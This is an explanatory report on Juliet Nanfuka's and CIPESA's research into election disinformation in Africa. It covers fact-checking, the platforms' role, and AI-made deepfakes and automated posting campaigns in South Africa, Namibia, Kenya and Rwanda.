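# Juliet Nanfuka on AI-generated disinformation and African elections

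## Who Juliet Nanfuka is and how she explains election disinformation

Juliet Nanfuka is a Uganda-based researcher who writes about digital rights in Africa, often about how governments and parties affect online debate during elections. She works for CIPESA, which lists her as Research and Communications Officer. She studied journalism at Rhodes University in South Africa and has a background in media and market research. According to African Liberty, her job includes reviewing technology policy, writing about developments that affect people's rights online and building relationships with digital rights advocates.

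The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA) is a think tank that researches and campaigns on how African governments treat information and communication technology (ICT). It also organizes the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa, a yearly meeting on digital rights.

Because Nanfuka does both research and communications, some of what appears under her byline is her own argument and some is her account of work by colleagues. Her writing on elections goes back at least to January 2021, when in *Uganda's 2021 Election* (2021) she called that vote a textbook case of how authoritarian African governments run polls. Her main texts since then are:

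- An article for CIPESA ahead of the 2024 elections, by Nanfuka alone. It has no date, but she refers to a meeting of October 2023 and looks forward to the coming year's votes.
- "Disinformation in Uganda's 2021 elections", a chapter by Nanfuka alone in Roberts and Karekwaivanane's *Digital Disinformation in Africa* (2024), an academic collection.
- *A tapestry of actors, attitudes, and impact* (2024), a study of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. Nanfuka wrote it with Victor Kapiyo, Victor Mabutho and Wairagala Wakabi, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published it on 13 June 2024.
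- *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report...* (2025), an article in which Nanfuka presents CIPESA's research on AI and democracy in 14 countries. The findings are CIPESA's. The editorial team named in CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025) does not include her.
- Two articles on Uganda's election of January 2026, both by Nanfuka alone. CIPESA (2026) carries the earlier one, *Uganda's Election and the Lingering Legacy of Internet Blockage*, which she wrote on 13 January, two days before the vote. In the later one, from about 19 January, Nanfuka (2026) deals with the aftermath of the internet shutdown.

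She has also spoken on the subject. In 2023 she co-organised a workshop, *Disinformation erodes fortitude of African civil society* (2023), at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting. After the 2026 vote she gave an interview for ISS Today's *Did Uganda's internet shutdowns during elections backfire?*, which quotes her on the shutdown but not on AI. By August 2026 she had turned to false claims about climate, in *CIPESA and UNESCO Partner on Project to Strengthen Climate Change Information Integrity* (2026).

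### The terms

Disinformation is false or misleading information that people spread to deceive, manipulate or confuse others. In her chapter for Roberts and Karekwaivanane, Nanfuka uses the word more narrowly, for falsehoods that people deliberately spread for political ends. During Uganda's 2021 campaign, for example, accounts that supported the ruling party posted a photograph of rioters wrecking a road and blamed followers of the opposition candidate Robert Kyagulanyi, the pop star better known as Bobi Wine. One user posted it eleven times. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online campaigns, traced the picture to a riot in 2011.

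Misinformation is false information passed on by people who do not mean to deceive. During Nigeria's 2020 protests against police brutality, a claim spread that soldiers were not allowed to shoot anyone carrying the national flag. A former senior officer told the BBC that no such practice existed. According to CIPESA's *Disinformation Pathways and Effects* (2022), the claim gave protesters a false sense of security, and they kept vigil at the protest ground. Anyone who forwarded it in good faith was spreading misinformation, even if the person who started it meant to deceive.

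Disinformation differs from misinformation in intent, which outsiders can rarely see and Nanfuka does not always establish. One of her examples is a Facebook video of uniformed people bundling others into a police truck, with a caption that placed the scene in Uganda. A fact-checker found that the video came from Zimbabwe. Nanfuka calls this a clear case of disinformation. She shows that the caption was false and suited the opposition, but gives no evidence of whether the person who posted it knew it was false. Some of what she counts as disinformation may therefore be misinformation by her own definition.

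Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. A campaign worker might ask a chatbot for fifty differently worded posts praising a candidate and get them within a minute.

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that convincingly shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. CIPESA gives a fairly harmless Kenyan example, a video that purported to show the opposition leader Raila Odinga watching his rival William Ruto sing a gospel song. CIPESA's 2022 definition was broader, covering any images, audio and video that falsely depict people, objects or scenes, and it did not mention AI. The difference matters because much false election video involves no AI. In Uganda, a genuine two-year-old recording of Nick Carter, a politician in Boston, was falsely captioned as Joe Biden demanding Bobi Wine's release.

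Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Meta's term for groups of accounts, with fake accounts at the centre, that work together to mislead people about who is behind them or how popular something is. Three days before Uganda's vote in January 2021, Facebook removed 220 accounts, 32 pages, 59 groups and 139 Instagram accounts for this. The network was linked to the Government Citizens Interaction Center, part of the government's media arm, and spent about 5,000 US dollars on advertising. Meta's rule concerns how accounts behave, so a network of fake accounts would break it even if everything they posted were accurate.

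### Who starts it and who spreads it

Nanfuka gives her general account of disinformation in an article she wrote ahead of the 2024 elections. She begins with the state, writing that in many instances governments "appear to be key instigators". The article is short and offers little evidence for this. The evidence is in her chapter on Uganda and in CIPESA's 2022 study of Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda. She cites the study but is not among its named contributors.

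For *Disinformation Pathways and Effects*, CIPESA and its partners interviewed 90 people, including journalists, regulators, fact-checkers, lawyers and influencers, and examined disinformation that fact-checkers had already exposed. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, the study concluded that the chief instigators are political actors, namely governments, ruling parties and opposition parties. Such interviews can show who takes part in disinformation and how, but not what share of it comes from the state.

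The most common methods CIPESA found were simple. In astroturfing, a central organiser has many accounts pose as ordinary citizens who happen to agree. In brigading, a group drowns out a different opinion by flooding the person who posted it with replies. Organisers also have many people share the same item at once so that it trends, and they open accounts in the names of celebrities or news organisations.

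Nanfuka's best evidence of large-scale manipulation in the incumbent's favour comes from Uganda's 2016 election. CIPESA estimated at the time that 5,000 bots, software that posts automatically, were promoting President Yoweri Museveni on Twitter. Observers grew suspicious because many accounts were posting identical words. Nanfuka notes that the ruling party had hired American political marketing firms, but that nobody established whether they were involved with the bots.

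Nanfuka thinks disinformation predates social media. In 1977 Idi Amin's government announced that Archbishop Janani Luwum and two cabinet ministers had died in a car accident, while journalists argued that they had been murdered. She thinks a government that controls broadcasting now has to compete with other sources of information.

Nanfuka also includes opposition groups and activists in her account. In the 2021 campaign, people shared a screenshot in which Barack Obama seemed to endorse Bobi Wine on Twitter. BBC Reality Check found that Obama had posted nothing on the subject that day. Nanfuka doesn't treat the government and the opposition as equals, because opposition efforts looked less organised and less well funded, and no platform labelled any of them coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The absence of labels is weaker evidence than it seems, since she also worries that platforms concentrate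 on governments and let opposition falsehoods pass.

Instigators reach the public through people who post for money, whom Nanfuka calls "influencers for hire". In Kenya, Mozilla Foundation researchers found that organisers sent influencers money, instructions and ready-made content. According to the Mozilla figures, which CIPESA reports, influencers earned 10 to 15 dollars for three campaigns a day, with retainers of up to 250 dollars a month. Some people rented out verified accounts with large followings. One of the researchers described a typical job in WIRED's *In Kenya, Influencers Are Hired to Spread Disinformation* (2021). After High Court judges struck down a bill to amend the constitution, many tweets accused them of bribery and drug dealing, and the topic became one of the most popular in the country.

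In her chapter, Nanfuka quotes a Ugandan influencer who said of the work, "It is a game of trending and no one cares" what people put out. This helps explain why corrections have little effect on hired posters, who are paid by the tweet and need not believe a claim or even share the politics behind it.

Nanfuka says disinformation spreads because many Africans reach the internet mainly through social media. She calls this reliance one of its primary catalysts. This is plausible for people who are online. Someone who uses only Facebook and WhatsApp sees a false claim and any correction in the same feed, and data prices discourage looking elsewhere. According to figures in her chapter, a gigabyte could cost an average Ugandan up to 16.2 per cent of a month's income.

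By her own figures, Uganda had 3.4 million social media users in a population of about 44 million at the time of the 2021 election, and only 1 per cent of the population used Twitter, so most voters cannot have seen these campaigns directly. But journalists and politicians were heavily over-represented in that 1 per cent, so the campaigns may have reached voters indirectly, through newsrooms and radio. CIPESA describes something similar in Kenya, where mainstream media amplified false stories from social media because they had checked them poorly.

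### Foreign involvement and Cambridge Analytica

Nanfuka argues that disinformation in Africa is growing beyond domestic networks to include foreign governments and other outside actors. Her example is Cambridge Analytica, a London political consultancy, which she says tried to sway opinion towards the ruling party in Kenya's elections. She dates these elections to 2018, but Kenya held its presidential election in August 2017 and, after the Supreme Court annulled the result, voted again that October. The firm's role became international news in March 2018, when Channel 4 News broadcast film of its executives boasting about it.

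CIPESA gives the correct year and more detail. It says the firm used sponsored posts, false news and attack advertisements on Facebook and WhatsApp to flatter the incumbent, Uhuru Kenyatta, and smear Odinga.

The case is reasonable evidence that a foreign firm took part in a Kenyan campaign, but it does not show that the firm changed the outcome. Nanfuka claims only that the firm made "various efforts". CIPESA writes that it "purportedly" manipulated the online debate. CIPESA describes the campaign's methods but gives no figure for opinions changed or votes won. The executives' boasts are poor evidence, because consultants have good reason to exaggerate their influence. Kenyatta won the October rerun, but he was a sitting president and Odinga boycotted the vote, so we can't infer much from his win about the effect of the advertising.

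It is also an awkward example of an external threat, because the beneficiary was Kenya's own ruling party. Facebook's removals are better examples. In October 2019 the company dismantled a Russian campaign aimed at eight African countries, and in December 2020 it suspended three networks run by French and Russian operators, with almost 500 accounts, groups and pages in total. Outside involvement is also older than Nanfuka's article implies. Her chapter begins its history of Ugandan disinformation with the broadcasting service that Britain set up in 1954, partly to counter the independence movement.

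### Where AI enters

Nanfuka mentions AI in only one phrase, late in the pre-2024 article, when she lists four things that make disinformation harder to fight: scarce fact-checking resources, shrinking access to platforms' data, "more sinister tactics" that AI makes possible, and limited digital literacy. She does not rank them or say how they interact, but her other work gives some idea.

Nanfuka notes in her chapter that by the time fact-checkers flag a falsehood, it has often served its political purpose. If fakes were produced faster and the same few people had to check them, fact-checkers would fall further behind. Many recipients are poorly placed to check for themselves. CIPESA found that few people question a manipulated image before sharing it, and pictures reach people who read little.

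Her own research depended on access to platform data. To study the 2021 campaign, she collected every tweet from two weeks in November 2020 that used either of two rival hashtags, one condemning "hooliganism" and the other police brutality. She chose Twitter partly because researchers could then get its content for free. As platforms close the interfaces that allow this kind of bulk collection, outsiders lose the ability to spot coordinated campaigns.

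Generative AI makes disinformation even harder to spot. Identical wording gave away Museveni's bots in 2016, but a language model can phrase every post differently. AI probably matters more for what it lets a small team fake convincingly, such as a candidate's voice or face, than for the money it saves. In *AI disinformation could threaten Africa's elections* (2025), Gerhäusser and Schwikowski quote Hendrik Sittig of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, who says that people can now produce deepfakes at home for free. But cost hardly held Kenyan campaigns back, since a day's work cost them only 10 to 15 dollars.

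Nanfuka doesn't name any AI-made video, recording or text in that article. She does give examples in her 2025 article, citing CIPESA's reports of deepfakes in South Africa's 2024 election and of automated campaigns elsewhere.

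## The 2024 study of four countries: platforms and fact-checkers

Nanfuka's fullest account of the people who fight election disinformation is the four-country study she co-wrote in 2024. Nanfuka, Kapiyo and colleagues ask which efforts against disinformation succeed and where they go wrong in *Ein Geflecht aus Akteur:innen, Haltungen und Auswirkungen*, the German edition. The four authors do not say who wrote which chapter, so the arguments belong to all of them.

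### How they did the study

The authors combined desk research, interviews with people they chose for their knowledge of the subject, and an online survey of journalists, fact-checkers, social network analysts, researchers and human rights defenders. They designed the survey to map the groups that counter election disinformation and to find out how far the media pick up those groups' work.

They chose the countries to compare authoritarian with democratic states and to study disinformation in different kinds of crisis, such as elections and civil war. Following published ratings, they class Congo as a moderate autocracy, Ethiopia and Kenya as hybrid regimes, and South Africa as a deficient democracy. South Africa ranked 25th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2023, and the other three ranked between 116th and 130th. Because only South Africa is classed as a democracy, the comparison can't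 separate the effect of democracy from the effects of the country's other characteristics.

The study does not give the number of interviews or survey responses. Like CIPESA's 2022 interviews, the answers show how practitioners see the problem, not how much disinformation voters saw or whether it changed any votes. Nanfuka and her colleagues finished the study before South Africa voted in May 2024, so their favourable view of its arrangements is based on plans and earlier elections.

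### What they found in each country

In Congo, some journalists take money for covering events, an old practice known as *coupage*. The authors think this helps disinformation get into the mainstream media. Politicians own most of the private outlets, and only 23 per cent of the population has internet access, so a false story can reach far more people by radio than online.

The Ethiopian example is an audio clip from the 2021 election, published by Kello Media, an opposition outlet in the United States. In it, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed seemed to say he would rather die than give up office. Someone had spliced the clip together from his earlier speeches, using ordinary audio editing to make the kind of fake that people now fear from voice cloning. The BBC's Amharic service noticed jumps in the sound and changes in volume and quality.

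Kenya may have the most developed disinformation industry of the four countries. In 2022, campaigners there used coded local terms to evade hate speech detection on Facebook and Twitter. They also moved to video, where text analysis doesn't work, and to WhatsApp and Telegram, which have less oversight.

The authors trace a story about "economic apartheid" in South Africa to Bell Pottinger, a London public relations firm that stirred up racial tension to distract from a scandal about the Gupta family's ties to President Jacob Zuma. The scheme came to light in 2017, but parts of the story were still circulating when the authors wrote.

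Bell Pottinger is a better example of foreign involvement than Cambridge Analytica, which Nanfuka used in her own article. She and her co-authors now report little new evidence of foreign influence in Kenya and think the manipulation there is mainly domestic.

### The case against the platforms

Nanfuka and colleagues make three complaints about social media companies. One is that the companies invest too little in content moderation (finding, labelling, limiting or removing posts that break their rules), and least of all in African languages. A survey respondent told them that platforms leave harmful posts up even after someone reports them, or act too late. The study gives no budgets or numbers of moderators, so it shows that practitioners are dissatisfied but not how far moderation falls short.

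In July 2022 the campaign group Global Witness published a study of how Facebook handled hate speech in advertisements in Kenya. According to ARTICLE 19's *Kenya* (2022), Facebook's systems failed to detect it in either Kiswahili or English. The failure in English suggests that hiring more speakers of African languages, though badly needed, would not be enough.

The authors also object that platforms earn money from election advertising that contains disinformation. In 2021, when hired influencers were attacking Kenya's High Court judges, Twitter ran paid advertising connected with hashtags such as #Justice4Sale. Their other Kenyan example is weaker. Facebook and Twitter carried political advertisements on election day, when Kenyan law forbids campaigning, but an advertisement can break that law and still be accurate.

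The last complaint, according to Ainembabazi's summary of the study for CIPESA, is that platforms make it "expensive and cumbersome" for African researchers to get data on political advertising. A campaign can aim an advertisement at a narrow group, so people outside the group may never see it. Without the platform's records, researchers can't tell who paid for it, how much they paid, or whom the campaign was trying to reach. According to the Daily Maverick, South African monitors built their own repository to track political advertisements for the 2024 election.

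Access has not become much easier since. In allAfrica's June 2024 report *South Africa*, William Bird of the watchdog Media Monitoring Africa said that high costs and closed platforms left his staff fighting "with our hands tied behind our back". Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, that August. The four authors had listed it among the partners of iVerify, a Kenyan fact-checking project. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, is open only to researchers whose applications succeed.

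### AI and the methods of fact-checkers

The study says little about AI. Nanfuka and colleagues give it two paragraphs at the end of their chapter on platforms and a few sentences elsewhere. They worry that language models could write news articles and personalised propaganda, fake public opinion in comment sections and even persuade people one to one. In their conclusions, they list deepfakes among several techniques in growing use, along with old footage passed off as new. They identify no deepfake from any of the four countries, so their discussion of AI is a forecast. They mainly predicted that much AI-made disinformation in 2024 would go unnoticed, because most groups in the region lack the expertise to recognise it.

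The prediction is based on a survey in which most respondents said they use basic or moderate methods to detect and counter disinformation, even as the methods for producing it grow more sophisticated. The study doesn't define "basic" or "moderate", but it explains that groups working in a single country tend to have the weakest tools, while pan-African and international organisations have larger datasets, more expertise and sometimes a contact at the platforms.

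Basic methods can work well. A careful listener could hear the splices in the Abiy clip, and someone exposed the false picture of Ugandan rioters by finding the 2011 original. But an AI-generated picture of a riot has no original to find, so the checker has to look for flaws in the image or establish by other means that the riot never took place. Both take longer, and flaws get harder to find with each generation of image models.

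### Three attempts at cooperation

The authors put much of their hope in coalitions. Kenya's National Coalition on Freedom of Expression and Content Moderation (FECOMO) brings together more than 20 state bodies, civil society groups and media organisations to try to ensure that moderation deals with harmful posts while protecting free speech. UNESCO and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 launched it, according to KICTANet's *National Coalition on Freedom of Expression and Content Moderation*. ARTICLE 19 planned for the members to own and coordinate it together.

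FECOMO works mostly through meetings, training and policy proposals:

- More than 50 active members met in Nairobi in September 2024, the UN (2024) reported, to discuss how to apply its new principles on information integrity.
- The coalition sent the UN its views on a proposed code of conduct for platforms, as described in UNESCO's *Kenyan Coalition publishes recommendations on the proposed UN Code of Conduct*.
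- In March 2026 BAKE (2026), the Bloggers Association of Kenya, announced training for online creators that covers deepfakes and FECOMO's role.

This may improve the rules over several years, but it won't get a false post taken down on the eve of a vote. The coalition's members also include a state regulator, the Communications Authority of Kenya, as TechTrendsKE's *Paradigm Initiative joins the National Coalition on Freedom of Expression* (2023) notes. A regulator can press platforms in ways a charity can't, but Nanfuka regards governments as leading instigators of disinformation. The authors mention FECOMO's training of reporters and bloggers in their account of Kenya's 2022 election, but ARTICLE 19 expected to launch the coalition only in January 2023, so that election doesn't show whether the coalition works.

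South Africa's system is more practical. Before the 2024 vote, the Electoral Commission (IEC) signed a framework of cooperation with Google, Meta, TikTok and Media Monitoring Africa. Media Monitoring Africa runs Real411, a website where anyone can report disinformation, hate speech, incitement or harassment. The organisation dates the service to 2019 and calls it a world first (Media Monitoring Africa, 2024). Staff vetted complaints before passing them on, according to DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa’s 2024 elections* (2024).

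SAnews' *LGE 2026* (2026) sets out the procedure. Suppose a voter sees a video of an election official moving ballot boxes, with a caption that calls it theft:

1. She submits a complaint to Real411 with the link and any other evidence.
2. The Digital Complaints Committee checks whether the complaint falls within its scope.
3. A sub-committee decides what to do. It can refer the case to the IEC, the police, the Human Rights Commission, the Press Ombud or the Electoral Court.
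4. Real411 tells her the outcome, which it also makes public.
5. If she disagrees, she can write to the secretariat with her complaint number and reasons, and an appeals committee takes over.

Polity's *The Electoral Code of Conduct on Countering Disinformation* (2026) explains that Real411's operator investigates and recommends a remedy to the IEC and the platforms. Real411 can't remove the video itself. The design's strength is that the complainant gets a reasoned answer that others can inspect. Nanfuka and colleagues write that Real411 was instrumental in tackling disinformation in 2019 and 2021, but their source is Real411's own description of itself.

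In 2024 the Association of African Election Authorities published common principles and guidelines for digital and social media in elections. These are advisory, so an election commission that wants platforms to review posts quickly still needs an arrangement like South Africa's.

### Kenya's fact-checkers and the "timing trap"

When Kenya voted in August 2022, it had one of Africa's strongest networks of fact-checkers. Newspapers had their own fact-checking desks, and Africa Check and PesaCheck worked alongside them. The four authors acknowledge that disinformation was still widespread.

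The political scientist Michael Asiedu interviewed practitioners and analysed 150 fact-checks from the election. In allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), he concludes that fact-checkers were caught in a "timing trap". False claims usually began in closed WhatsApp and Telegram groups, which fact-checkers can't monitor, and had spread before anyone outside saw them. Checking was slow because fact-checkers had to establish exactly what was claimed, gather evidence, contact the institutions involved and get an editor's approval. When the correction came, partisans judged it by which side it helped. Fact-checkers told Asiedu that people accused them of bias whatever they checked.

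His main example is a forged notice on the electoral commission's letterhead, which announced 6,000 new polling stations in areas that favoured one candidate. It began to spread on 14 July 2022, and people had shared it thousands of times before Africa Check confirmed on 18 July that it was fake. The case shows how widely a claim can spread in four days. It is weaker evidence that corrections come too late to matter, because Kenyans had three weeks to see this one before they voted on 9 August. An analysis of published fact-checks also cannot show how many people read them or changed their minds.

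Still, Asiedu's argument is a problem for anyone who relies mainly on fact-checking. The four authors call for more investment in it, and money could pay for more checkers and wider distribution, but it can't do much about closed groups or partisan distrust. Asiedu thinks the trap is worse in some places than in others. Kenya's race was polarised and close, with fewer than 250,000 votes between the candidates, and four electoral commissioners publicly disowned the result. He thinks corrections had a better chance of working in Ghana in 2024.

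Fact-checkers also depend on the companies they criticise. Africa Check published its correction of the forged notice under Meta's fact-checking programme, in which Meta pays outside organisations to review posts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. The announcement did not cover Africa, but it showed that Meta could withdraw fact-checkers' funding and access whenever it chose.

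### South Africa's local elections of November 2026

South Africa went into its local elections on 4 November 2026 with a stronger version of the system that the four authors had praised. The IEC renewed its agreement with the platforms and added Microsoft, according to SAnews' *IEC enters into partnership to counter disinformation* (2026). It also issued a binding code against disinformation for parties, candidates and anyone acting for them. They must check claims before sharing them and retract false ones within 36 hours of learning the truth, according to Naki's *IEC vows strict implementation of fake news code* (2026). The code still permits satire, opinion and fair criticism, according to the South African Government's *Electoral Commission introduces new Disinformation Code ahead of 2026 Local Government Elections* (2026).

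People did report what they saw. Two weeks before the vote the IEC had received more than 700 complaints, many about misused photographs and AI-generated content, according to Patel (2026), in *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints, enlists Google, Meta and TikTok*. These were reports, and nobody had confirmed that all of them concerned falsehoods. A researcher quoted in Moxii Africa's *IEC emerges as major disinformation target as vote counting continues* likewise spoke of about 700 reported items. (Moxii Africa is the new name of Media Monitoring Africa.)

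Although this is more than double the 289 disinformation complaints to Real411 that the Daily Maverick counts for the 2024 election, complaint totals can't show whether there was more disinformation or how quickly anyone acted on it. They cover different categories and periods, and they rise when more people hear of the service. For the same election, Orange Farm News' *Media Monitoring Africa (MMA) flags over 300 cases of mis/disinformation* gives more than 1,000 complaints of all kinds, with over 300 flagged as false or misleading. Daily Maverick's *Disinformation in a time of Covid-19* (2021) reported an average of 3.7 complaints a day in the last two weeks before the 2021 local elections.

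The day after the vote, ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026) broke down 34 Real411 complaints by platform, without stating the period they covered. X, formerly Twitter, accounted for 20 complaints (58.8 per cent) and TikTok for eight. X joined the South African partnership in 2021 but was not among the partners in 2024 or 2026. The IEC's chief electoral officer, Sy Mamabolo, says the agreement gives the commission direct access to the platforms and allows "instantaneous remedial action". If the 34 complaints are even roughly typical, most of the trouble was on a platform the agreement does not cover. The commission's direct access also does not give independent researchers the data that Nanfuka and her co-authors wanted.

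In February the IEC's chairperson, Mosotho Moepya, warned of false claims made with generative AI and aimed at single wards (SAnews, *IEC flags generative AI and hyper-local disinformation as risk*, 2026). By late October the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change, which monitors social media, had found AI-generated videos, posts and party scorecards in the campaign. Tom Gshlain, a researcher at the Centre, told Mzekandaba that a politician caught on a genuine recording can now dismiss it as AI (*AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts*, 2026).

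Yet the incidents that Mamabolo described after the vote were simpler. People posted videos of election staff without context and claimed that something improper was happening. Tshikota (2026), in *Misinformation, disinformation and the threat to electoral integrity*, had warned a week earlier that campaigns were trying to discredit the commission itself. An AI detector can't help with a genuine video, but a phone call to the polling station might establish what happened within minutes. The basic methods that worried the four authors are the right ones for this kind of falsehood.

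The government's response was harsher than Real411's. In SAnews' *Government reiterates warning against election misinformation* (2026), the deputy government spokesperson, William Baloyi, called misinformation and disinformation "criminal acts" and said the police had made arrests. His examples included people sharing photographs of their own marked ballots. This breaks electoral rules, but the photographs are real, so grouping it with disinformation makes it harder to know what the arrests were for.

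On 8 November the IEC declared the elections free and fair. Turnout was 52 per cent, up from 45.9 per cent in 2021, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Many things affect turnout, so it would be wrong to credit the rise to the partnership or the code. The share of voters who felt confident of recognising fake news fell from 62 per cent in 2023 to 52 per cent in 2025/26, according to an IEC survey reported in September in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Only 18 per cent said they regularly verify election information before they like or share it, and a complaints service depends on people questioning whether posts are true.

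## Deepfakes and automated campaigns: the evidence from 2024 onwards

In the 2024 study, Nanfuka and her co-authors could only forecast what AI would do to African elections, but by late 2025 she had cases to report. In her article on the 2025 State of Internet Freedom report, she calls false content made with AI "a critical threat to electoral integrity" and gives examples from South Africa, Kenya, Namibia and Rwanda. She gives each at most a sentence and cites only the report, so judging the claim requires tracing the examples to their original sources.

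CIPESA published the report in September 2025. Researchers in 14 countries reviewed literature, laws and policies, and interviewed people they picked from government, civil society, universities, the media and technology companies. Melissa Tsungai Zisengwe covered South Africa, Francis Monyango covered Kenya, Nashilongo Gervasius covered Namibia and Louis Gitinywa covered Rwanda. The editors were Wairagala Wakabi, Edrine Wanyama, Lilian Nalwoga, Paul Kimumwe and Victor Kapiyo. In describing its method, CIPESA doesn't say how many interviews were done. Like the earlier studies, this one can't show how common the problem is, especially because many of its examples come from fact-checkers, who tend to pick claims that are already spreading.

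Some of the examples are also doubtful. CIPESA reports more than 50 AI-assisted disinformation campaigns during Cameroon's "2024 municipal elections", but its source is a declaration from June 2023. CIPESA also says that cloned voices of Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, circulated online, and cites a fact-check from June 2021. This seems to refer to a clip that someone spliced together from his old speeches without AI. The cases Nanfuka chose have better sources, though these don't always support her wording.

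### South Africa: Trump endorses a party

On 9 March 2024 Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla posted a video on X in which Donald Trump appeared to urge South Africans to vote for uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), the new party of her father, the former president Jacob Zuma. In *Disinformation, governance and the South African election*, Van Damme describes her as a prominent leader in the party and the first person to share the clip, but nobody has established who made it.

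The tool was allegedly Parrot AI, a celebrity voice generator. A user picks a famous person, types a script and gets a video of that person reading it, and can choose to remove the watermark. Van Damme thought the pictures were shoddy but the voice was convincing, including the mistakes a foreigner makes with African words. According to CIPESA's *Disinformation and Electoral Integrity in South Africa's 2024 Polls*, the clip lasted 30 seconds and also appeared on TikTok.

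Many X users called the clip a fake, though some were unsure. Van Damme suspects that people rejected it mainly because Trump was so unlikely to back a South African party. That reasoning would be little help against a fake of a local politician saying something in character. The news agency AFP then confirmed that the clip was an altered NBC interview from 2017, so searching for the original footage worked even on an AI fake. Alexander (2024) published a correction on 28 March, two months before the vote on 29 May. Africa Check's *Doctored video does not show Trump backing new South African party* also reported that the clip was fake.

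Allen and Nehring (2025), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa*, found that the clip was the most-shared AI content of the election, according to Gerhäusser and Schwikowski. Neither they nor Van Damme gives a number of views. X was not a partner in the Electoral Commission's agreement with the platforms, so the commission had no agreed channel for a complaint about Zuma-Sambudla's post, though it did have one for the copies on TikTok.

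MK, a party less than a year old, came third with more than 14 per cent of the vote. Zuma already had a large following, and no one is known to have asked voters whether they had seen the video or believed it, so there is no good basis for crediting the video with the result.

It was not typical of the campaign either. In *Testing the fault lines*, Finlay, Makena and colleagues (2024) sampled fake content from recent elections in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal. Most of the South African content attacked the integrity of the election. People can make false claims about ballot boxes without AI, and these may do more damage than a celebrity endorsement because they give losers a reason to reject the result.

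### Namibia: crude fakes of both sides

For Namibia, CIPESA relies on a bulletin by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), which runs the fact-checking service Namibia Fact Check. In IPPR's *AI and the 2024 elections* (2025), the researchers describe these fakes:

- In April 2024 a video spread on WhatsApp in which Joe Biden praised the ruling party, Swapo, and its presidential candidate, Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah. CIPESA misdates this to November, the month of the election.
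- From May, another video claimed that Britain controlled the opposition party Independent Patriots for Change and that its leader, Panduleni Itula, was a British citizen.
- In October, voice notes circulated in which Bernadus Swartbooi, who led a different opposition party, seemed to make vulgar and tribalist remarks about Itula.
- Later that month, images and videos showed Nandi-Ndaitwah collapsing at a rally, to suggest that she was too old and ill to govern.

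Nanfuka writes that people used "deepfake technology" against opponents in Namibia. IPPR says that deepfakes were "not an issue" and calls the fakes AI-generated "cheapfakes". The disagreement is partly about words. IPPR defines cheapfakes, using a definition it credits to Microsoft's Copilot, as fakes that don't rely on AI. Its researchers seem to mean that people used free online tools and got poor results. The collapse video visibly came from one of these tools. If we use the stricter definition, under which a deepfake has to be convincing, only the Swartbooi recording looks like a strong candidate.

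It also had the clearest consequence, because Swartbooi's party had to issue a statement denouncing it. IPPR doesn't identify who made the fakes, and it says several went viral but gives no figures. According to Namibia Fact Check's *Learning from #NamibiaElections2024*, WhatsApp was the main channel for false content, and outsiders can't count how often people forward a message there. Nandi-Ndaitwah won the election, but AI fakes had both promoted and attacked her, so we can't infer their effect on the vote from her victory.

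### Kenya: paid posters with AI pictures

Kenya held no general election between 2022 and the publication of Nanfuka's article, so the election fakes in CIPESA's report date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. One was a TikTok video in which the former head of the electoral commission seemed to say that Raila Odinga had won. Another was a recording in which William Ruto seemed to admit that his wealth came from corrupt deals.

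The best evidence of a coordinated campaign comes from the protests against a tax bill in mid-2024. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes a network of X accounts that defended Ruto, by then president, and attacked the protesters. Seven accounts posted the same thread, word for word, within three minutes. More than 40 accounts were new. Several posted very similar pictures of protesters waving Russian flags to support the claim that Russia was paying the protesters. The pictures were probably made with AI from similar prompts.

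DFRLab linked at least 29 accounts to Twiva, a marketing firm that connects influencers with advertisers. Some of the accounts had also promoted a supermarket chain. Twiva did not reply to DFRLab's questions, and DFRLab did not establish who paid for the political posts. Mozilla's researchers described this influencer business in 2021, and it now uses AI illustrations. Nanfuka's phrase "automated campaigns" may overstate how much of the work machines did.

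The campaign also seems to have failed to achieve its aims. Its hashtags usually faded within two days, the protesters' hashtags drew far more engagement, and Ruto withdrew the bill.

A more worrying Kenyan example came in February 2025, when a senior foreign ministry official, Korir Sing'oei, shared a deepfake of the CNN presenter Fareed Zakaria praising Kenya's peace diplomacy. The video was unrelated to an election, but it shows that a deepfake can deceive someone with good reason to check it.

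### Rwanda: inventing a crowd

In June 2024, a month before Rwanda's presidential election, researchers at Clemson University in the United States exposed a network of at least 464 X accounts that supported President Paul Kagame (Wack, Linvill and Warren, *Old Despots, New Tricks*, 2024). The accounts had posted more than 650,000 messages since January, some written with ChatGPT.

The operators sometimes revealed that they were using ChatGPT by pasting in their instructions along with its answer, such as "Sure, here are 50 content ideas for thanking RPF Inkotanyi", the ruling party. Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024) adds that most messages went out during working hours, with fewer at weekends, which suggests that people were posting as part of their day jobs.

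The network posted 650,000 messages in total. CIPESA says it mass-produced them with language models, but nobody knows what share AI wrote. The accounts averaged about eight messages each per day, which people could manage by hand. Just over half of the messages concerned the war in eastern Congo, so much of the campaign was not about the election.

Unlike Museveni's bots in 2016, the Rwandan accounts rarely posted identical text. Morgan Wack, one of the Clemson researchers, explains in an article on allAfrica that the accounts used ChatGPT to vary their wording. But OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) notes that there are only so many ways to make the same short point, so thousands of AI-written posts on one theme start to resemble each other.

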